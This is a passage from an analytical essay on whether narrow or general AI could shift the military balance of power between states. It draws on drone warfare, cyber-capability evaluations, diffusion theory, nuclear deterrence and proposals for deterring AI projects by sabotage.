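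Horowitz uses such cases to support his adoption-capacity theory. It predicts who will gain from a military innovation by looking at how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian companies already make something similar. Reorganisation is hardest when the innovation changes what a force considers its main task, or threatens the status of the people in charge, as the carrier threatened battleship admirals. Roughly, the theory gives four outcomes:

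| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap** | Many states adopt it and the balance barely moves (software that sorts drone footage) | States that adapt gain, including weaker ones (drone swarms in place of fighter aircraft) |
| **Expensive** | Rich states move further ahead (stealth aircraft) | Rich states that adapt gain most, and rich states that don't fall behind (aircraft carriers) |

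Money doesn't guarantee that a country will master a form of warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had worked on it for two decades when Horowitz wrote, and was only starting to become competent.

Aircraft carriers and their planes had no intelligence, yet they changed which navies could dominate the Pacific. Anyone who thinks AI must match all of human cognition before it can shift the balance of power has to explain why it would need so much more capability than earlier technologies did.

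The theory also suggests that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake. Horowitz noted in 2018 that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had hesitated to invest in drones. The American military had also declined to fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Jake Steckler (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, who has served as an army aviation officer, listed eight obstacles to the American military's use of AI, including cultural inertia, bureaucracy and testing requirements. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that America's problem with military AI is institutional, not technological. Both support Horowitz's account of what holds armed forces back, but neither shows that the United States has lost power as a result.

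### Tactical machines with strategic effects

Kenneth Payne of King's College London also expected specialized AI to change the balance of power, because a small advantage in speed or accuracy can decide a battle. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Payne (2018) expected the first military AI systems to be specialized and used in individual engagements, and thought they might outperform more general systems at their own tasks for a long time.

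His best example is a group of underwater robots that sense tiny distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. If a navy placed them at ocean chokepoints, enemy submarines would be harder to hide. Some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles, so robots that can only detect submarines could weaken a country's nuclear deterrent.

This could change relative power even if every navy had the robots. American missile submarines based in Georgia sail straight into the open Atlantic, but Chinese ones have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific, so China would have more to lose.

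But building such a barrier would be difficult. The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is about 250 km wide. If each robot could detect a submarine within 500 metres, a single row across the strait would need 250 robots. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the range would require a sensor that could detect a signal one-eighth as strong. The navy would need better sensors and batteries as well as AI, and the enemy would look for ways to destroy or deceive the robots.

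Payne also thought that more flexible AI would bring a greater military advantage. On his account, AGI would matter a great deal, but a state could gain an advantage before AGI arrived.

### When both sides have the weapon

A new weapon can change how states fight without making either side stronger relative to the other. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* analyses the war in Ukraine partly with equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. In his model of aimed fire, an army's fighting strength is:

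strength = effectiveness of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²

Suppose two armies each have 1,000 soldiers with an effectiveness of 1. Each army has a strength of 1 × 1,000², or 1,000,000, so they lose soldiers at the same rate. If drones double one army's effectiveness, its strength becomes 2,000,000. In a fight to the finish, it wins with about 707 soldiers left, since 2 × 707² is roughly the difference between the two strengths. If both armies have the drones, they are equal again, but each loses soldiers twice as fast.

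The article also applies the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Rivals may have to keep improving their drones just to avoid falling behind.

### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian developers have added software that can guide the drone for the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, but even half the improvement would be valuable.

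In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz said the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East showed that the character of warfare had definitely changed. He calls the change "precise mass", the use of accurate weapons in large numbers. But Russia has such weapons too, including the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target. The two sides' drones have mostly made it harder for either army to seize ground.

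The war at sea is a better candidate for a change in relative power. Ukraine has hardly any warships, but by 2024 its missiles and sea drones had driven much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol and helped to reopen a route for grain ships. But people steered most of the sea drones remotely, so little of this was due to AI.

*NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* argues that drones have already shifted the wider balance of power decisively towards NATO's adversaries. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) warns that the balance could shift rapidly towards China and other innovative countries unless the United States and Europe change course. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, which would help it in a war that depended on having many drones. But NATO's main task is to defend territory, and drones that make territory harder to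 seize should help with that.

The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, agrees that armies with drones now wear down armies without them, but he expects all sides to end up fighting with drones. Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks buying drones will not be enough, because armies also need the networks, factories and doctrine to use them quickly. If Kasapoglu is right, drones could shift the balance for the same reason carriers did. Ukraine's army adapted quickly with its country's survival at stake, but its experience is a poor guide to which armies would do the same in peacetime.

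### Targeting and intelligence

Project Maven began as an American military effort to identify objects in drone footage automatically. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of CSET reported that an army corps using its successor, the Maven Smart System, had matched the targeting performance of the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But the corps still has the same number of guns and shells, so finding targets faster makes it stronger only to the extent that it was short of targets.

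Intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. On either account, the case is poor evidence about the balance of power between states, because Hamas is not a state and Israel was already far stronger.

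General models may also have been used in military operations. Asia Times reports a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Claude in the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Little is publicly known about what Claude contributed, and the United States could have overpowered Venezuela without it.

### Attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well general models can attack computer networks. It builds simulated company networks and gives a model the task of taking control of one, which requires a long series of connected steps. It estimates that the first of these tests, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a model completed it for the first time. The results since then show how quickly the models have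 improved:

| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

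The first two networks were small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had stronger security and no weakness planted for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the test and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

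AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for this length at 4.7 months in February 2026, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. Two later models did better than either trend predicted. The exact rate is uncertain because the task set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more.

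The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than the researchers had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

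Attackers are already using AI against governments. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes attacks that autumn on the European Commission, the British welfare and pensions department and Canada's export permit system. Canada restored its system within days, and the Commission restored most of its applications in about four weeks. Nobody has shown that these attacks forced a government to change its policy.

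Disruption may be a poor measure of how much power an attack shifts, however. A state that quietly stole weapons designs for years could gain a great deal of power without shutting down a website, and Canada did not say whether the attackers had taken any information. A state that could switch off a rival's power stations might win a dispute without doing so. Attacks on networks are therefore the most plausible way for current AI to shift the balance of power, but there is no public evidence that they have done so.

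### Systems that are neither narrow nor fully general

GPT-6 Astra, the model that took over Zero Energy, is not narrow, because it can also learn unfamiliar games and write ordinary software. But it does not match people across the whole range of cognition. Horowitz allowed for such systems in 2018, when he placed "transformative AI" between narrow AI and superintelligent AGI. His forecast about narrow applications concerned programs that could never do more than one task, so software that only steers a drone supports it, but GPT-6 Astra does not.

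The claim that only AGI would shift the balance of power covers every system short of AGI, so a shift caused by Astra would still refute it. A defender might reply that Astra succeeded because of its breadth, since attacking an unfamiliar network requires forming and testing ideas as well as writing code. That would lend some support to the view that generality brings power, but it would also concede that partial generality can be enough. Calling Astra an AGI after it had shifted the balance would avoid the refutation but make the claim impossible to test.

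Tasks that bear on the balance of power differ in how much generality they need. Detecting a submarine needs almost none, and breaking into a network needs a lot. Running a military campaign for months probably also needs the lasting memory that current systems lack.

### Do rivals copy the gains away?

Defenders of the claim can argue that any gain from lesser AI will be temporary because rivals will copy the technology. Horowitz partly agrees. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects military uses based on commercial AI to spread quickly and, on their own, to have little effect on relative power. He makes an exception for specialised systems, such as software for managing a complex battle, which have fewer civilian counterparts and would be harder to copy.

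Evidence on network attacks supports the same conclusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best models anyone could download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China and North Korea have used a freely available AI tool that attackers also reportedly used against the European Commission.

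But a temporary advantage can have permanent results. In the mid-19th century every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, and Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. It defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871. Other armies then copied its methods, but Germany had already become a united empire.

Copying alone can also shift the balance of power. If a poor state can download an ability that once required a large and expensive intelligence service, it becomes stronger relative to the states that paid for one. In 2018, Horowitz thought rapid copying might narrow military gaps between countries, including the one between the United States and China. An AGI would also be software, so anyone who dismisses the gains from lesser AI because rivals can copy it needs to explain why they could not copy an AGI.

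## Would the first state with AGI gain a lasting advantage?

If one state built AGI first, its rivals could probably copy it. Whether that state stayed ahead would depend partly on how quickly it put the system to use, and earlier technological leaders have often fallen behind because they were slow to use what they had developed.

### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it matters much less. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines the decades before the First World War, when Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal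 parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. British engineers had developed many of the early ones, but American factories used them far more widely, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could set them up.

Adoption can take decades. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took about two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners who swapped it for one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work but often required a new building. Ding thinks electricity spread too late to explain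 America's rise, so he bases his case mainly on machine tools.

On this argument, a state that invents AGI could lose to one that uses it better, but people disagree about which state that would be. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck report that experts at an October 2025 conference thought China was ahead in adoption, with more public trust in AI and more government pressure to use it. Ding argued in 2023 that China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. His assessment came before most businesses had used a language model, so it may be out of date.

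AGI might also spread much faster than earlier technologies because it could do some of the work of adoption, such as reorganizing a factory, that people had to do for machines like the lathe. An AGI could study a firm's records, plan the new layout, rewrite the software and train the staff.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that this would remove the delay. He is one of the contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Even if an AGI had a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of details, and those people want different things. Suppose three ministries have to choose a site for a factory:

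| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | North | Centre | South |
| Industry | Centre | South | North |
| Transport | South | North | Centre |

Two of the three prefer North to Centre, two prefer Centre to South, and two prefer South to North. An AGI could not find a site that a majority prefers to each of the others, because none exists. A president could still pick one, as governments often do in wartime. Disagreements like this are a good reason to expect delays, but they would not stop a determined government.

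### How much is a four-month lead worth?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. The gap could be longer for AGI if its developer used the system only internally, because rivals could not study it or train their own models on its answers.

Theft could make the first state's lead much shorter. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, expects other states to stay close behind the United States because AI companies cannot reliably stop the most capable state hackers. He cites RAND experts who think the companies are years away from being able to do so.

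A thief would still need chips to run what it had stolen. If each copy of an AGI needs 1,000 chips, a state with 10 million chips can run 10,000 copies, while a thief with 1 million can run only 1,000. American controls on chip exports therefore limit how much a rival can use a stolen model, which is the best argument for them. The controls do seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and a president can relax them. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

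A short lead may be enough if AI improves quickly. If capability doubles at a steady rate and the follower makes the same progress later, then:

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A four-month lead is then worth:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1.1 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | about 400 times |

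The seven-month and four-month rows match the older and more recent doubling times of METR's time horizons. But a system that can do tasks twice as long doesn't make its owner twice as powerful, so these ratios are weak evidence about military or economic strength.

If each doubling is also faster than the last, the same lead becomes more valuable over time. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the last. After four months the leader is twice as capable as the follower. After seven months it is about 5 times as capable, and about three weeks later about 17 times. No real process could continue like this, because the doublings would become infinitely fast at eight months, but a few weeks of it would still turn a small lead into a large one. On the rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues, however, AI contributed too little to its own improvement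 to keep progress accelerating like this.

Progress would eventually slow, and the follower could then catch up. A temporary lead would become a lasting advantage only if the leader used it to gain something its rivals couldn't take back.

### The limits of intelligence in war

The most direct way to gain a lasting advantage would be to win a war. Weisiger, however, argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an army can attack through either of two mountain passes and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, an attacker with an AGI will still meet those troops half the time, because the AGI cannot predict a coin toss it has no information about.

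Intelligent plans can also be gambles. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if the Allies had seen through the deception sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it could not have removed the risk.

Weisiger accepts that AGI could act much faster than people, for example by directing swarms of drones. But the enemy would respond with countermeasures, as both sides have in Ukraine. Equipment also doesn't last long under heavy fire, so the supply of replacements limits what an army can do. An army that loses 1,000 drones a day and receives 800 will use up a stockpile of 10,000 in 50 days.

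This is a strong argument against the idea that intelligence alone wins wars, but it is weaker against Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI would also build the factories. Choosing a pass by coin toss doesn't help a defender who would lose at either one, and an army with enough drones can lose many and keep fighting. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so a lead in a new technology can help a state win territory. He still expects AGI to favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors would make them easier to hit.

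Even winning a war may not give a state lasting control. The United States easily defeated the armies of Iraq and the Taliban but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AGI could make occupation harder, because people who suspected a message was AGI propaganda might resist more strongly.

Jon Lindsay, who argued alongside Avi Goldfarb that AI makes human judgement more important, is much more dismissive. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) compares predictions about AGI to religious prophecies of the end of the world. He criticises a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, which predicts that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence reports, yet machines will be able to kill people with hardly any uncertainty. Lindsay thinks these claims contradict each other, so any conclusion could be drawn from them. He adds that AI companies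 and defence contractors profit from both hopes and fears about AGI.

Both claims can be true, though. A government might be unable to tell whether a video of enemy troops is real even though its missiles hit their targets. And people who profit from a prediction may still be right. Lindsay's point about money is a good reason to check the claims about AGI carefully, but he checks them less thoroughly than Weisiger does.

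### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are probably the biggest obstacle to turning a lead in AGI into dominance. A state with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to remove this ability: destroying all the enemy's weapons, stopping the order to launch them, or shooting them down.

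**Submarines.** Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could respond by playing submarine recordings underwater as decoys, or by interfering with the sensors. The attacker would also need to find every submarine at the same time, and the risk that one survives is large, as in the earlier example of ten submarines.

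**Mobile missiles.** Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. An attacker who has spotted a truck must bombard everywhere it could have reached by the time the warheads arrive:

area = π × (speed × delay)²

Suppose analysts need 30 minutes to recognise a truck in satellite images, and the attacker's missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then, a truck moving at 30 km an hour could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was photographed, an area of about 2,800 square km. If AI recognises the truck in one minute, the area falls to about 750 square km, but driving twice as fast would bring it back to about 3,000. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many effective countermeasures are this simple. Nets over roads and dummy trucks would also help, and a state wouldn't need AGI to use them.

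**Command systems.** The United States has more than 150 systems for detecting attacks and sending orders to its nuclear forces. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help an attacker most here, by finding ways to break into an enemy's network. But an attacker can't test its software on the real target without risking a war. Cutting communications also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

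Missile defences have less than half an hour to track warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help them tell real warheads from decoys, but decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Fearon adds that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle in bombs, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

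A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an enemy's 300 warheads would leave 15. Most academic theorists think that the prospect of losing even a few cities would still deter an attack. American governments, however, have long held that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes their threats more believable. If they are right, AGI could give a state more bargaining power without making a perfect first strike possible.

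Whether the advantage lasts could also depend on how fast AI improves. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could undermine mutual deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that rivals' weapons may be vulnerable for dangerous periods if AI improves faster than those rivals can adapt. A rival would notice a fleet of underwater sensors or a new missile shield, but it might not notice better software for analysing images the attacker already collects. Even then, nobody could have rehearsed the attack, and a president who ordered it would risk retaliation against the country's cities.

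If deterrence holds, a state with AGI could become far richer and better armed but still be unable to dictate terms to its nuclear rivals. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

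But only nine states have nuclear weapons. Other states would be much more exposed unless a nuclear ally protected them. Nuclear threats are also hard to believe in disputes over things like export markets or influence in a distant country. A state with AGI could therefore gain a great deal of power, perhaps permanently, without defeating any nuclear rival.

### When belief is enough

A government might go to war over AGI even if AGI would never have given its rival a decisive advantage. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders expect matters more for peace than what the technology can do. Suppose a leader thinks an attack on a rival's AI programme has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. On some scale, the attack would cost 10, including any retaliation, and domination by the rival would cost 100. If p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will otherwise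 dominate, attacking seems worthwhile when:

0.5 × p × 100 > 10

This is true whenever p is above 20 per cent, and a leader could reach that estimate by reading exaggerated claims about AGI.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how close their rivals are. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. She would prefer faster development, as long as governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and the use of computing power. She suggests that AGI might eventually help them predict how a rival would react to a blockade or a threat.

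Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them relax safeguards if competitors did, and companies had been giving outside testers less time. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but a state that hopes to win a race has good reason to avoid it. Her argument for openness is convincing, but it does little to support going faster.

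Mistaken beliefs could also affect nuclear forces directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers how beliefs about technological progress influence the risks states take when adding AI to nuclear systems. For example, a government that overestimated its rival's AI might rely on software that wasn't ready for part of its early warning.

The experts in Henry and Shattuck's report generally thought strikes on data centres were unlikely. They were more worried about cyberattacks and other sabotage short of open war.

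### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference in a training run, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, each state should decide that a bid for dominance isn't worth attempting. The three think the United States and China are already more or less in this position, and they recommend building data centres away from cities to limit any escalation.

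The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually easy to recognise. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must judge how close the rival is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in 2025. A state might miss a secret advance in software, or attack an ordinary data centre by mistake.

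MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, but Mueller argues that a government could not easily keep all of American AI exposed, because it is spread across many sites and several private companies. He also argues that a threat to answer sabotage with sabotage may not deter a state that is behind, because that state might gladly lose its own AI projects if its rival lost better ones.

MAIM could still make a government hesitate to race openly for superintelligence. But it would work best if everyone could see how close each project was to that goal, and AI projects have nothing as easy to count as missiles.

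Ordinary arms control would be difficult. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the same AI system can serve civilian and military purposes, so inspectors would need access to both commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors could check. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets.

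The United States and China have taken a smaller step. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November. If a data centre failed during an important training run, the channel could help officials establish that it was an accident. But a government that had sabotaged the run would probably deny it, so the other side would still need its own way to find out what happened.
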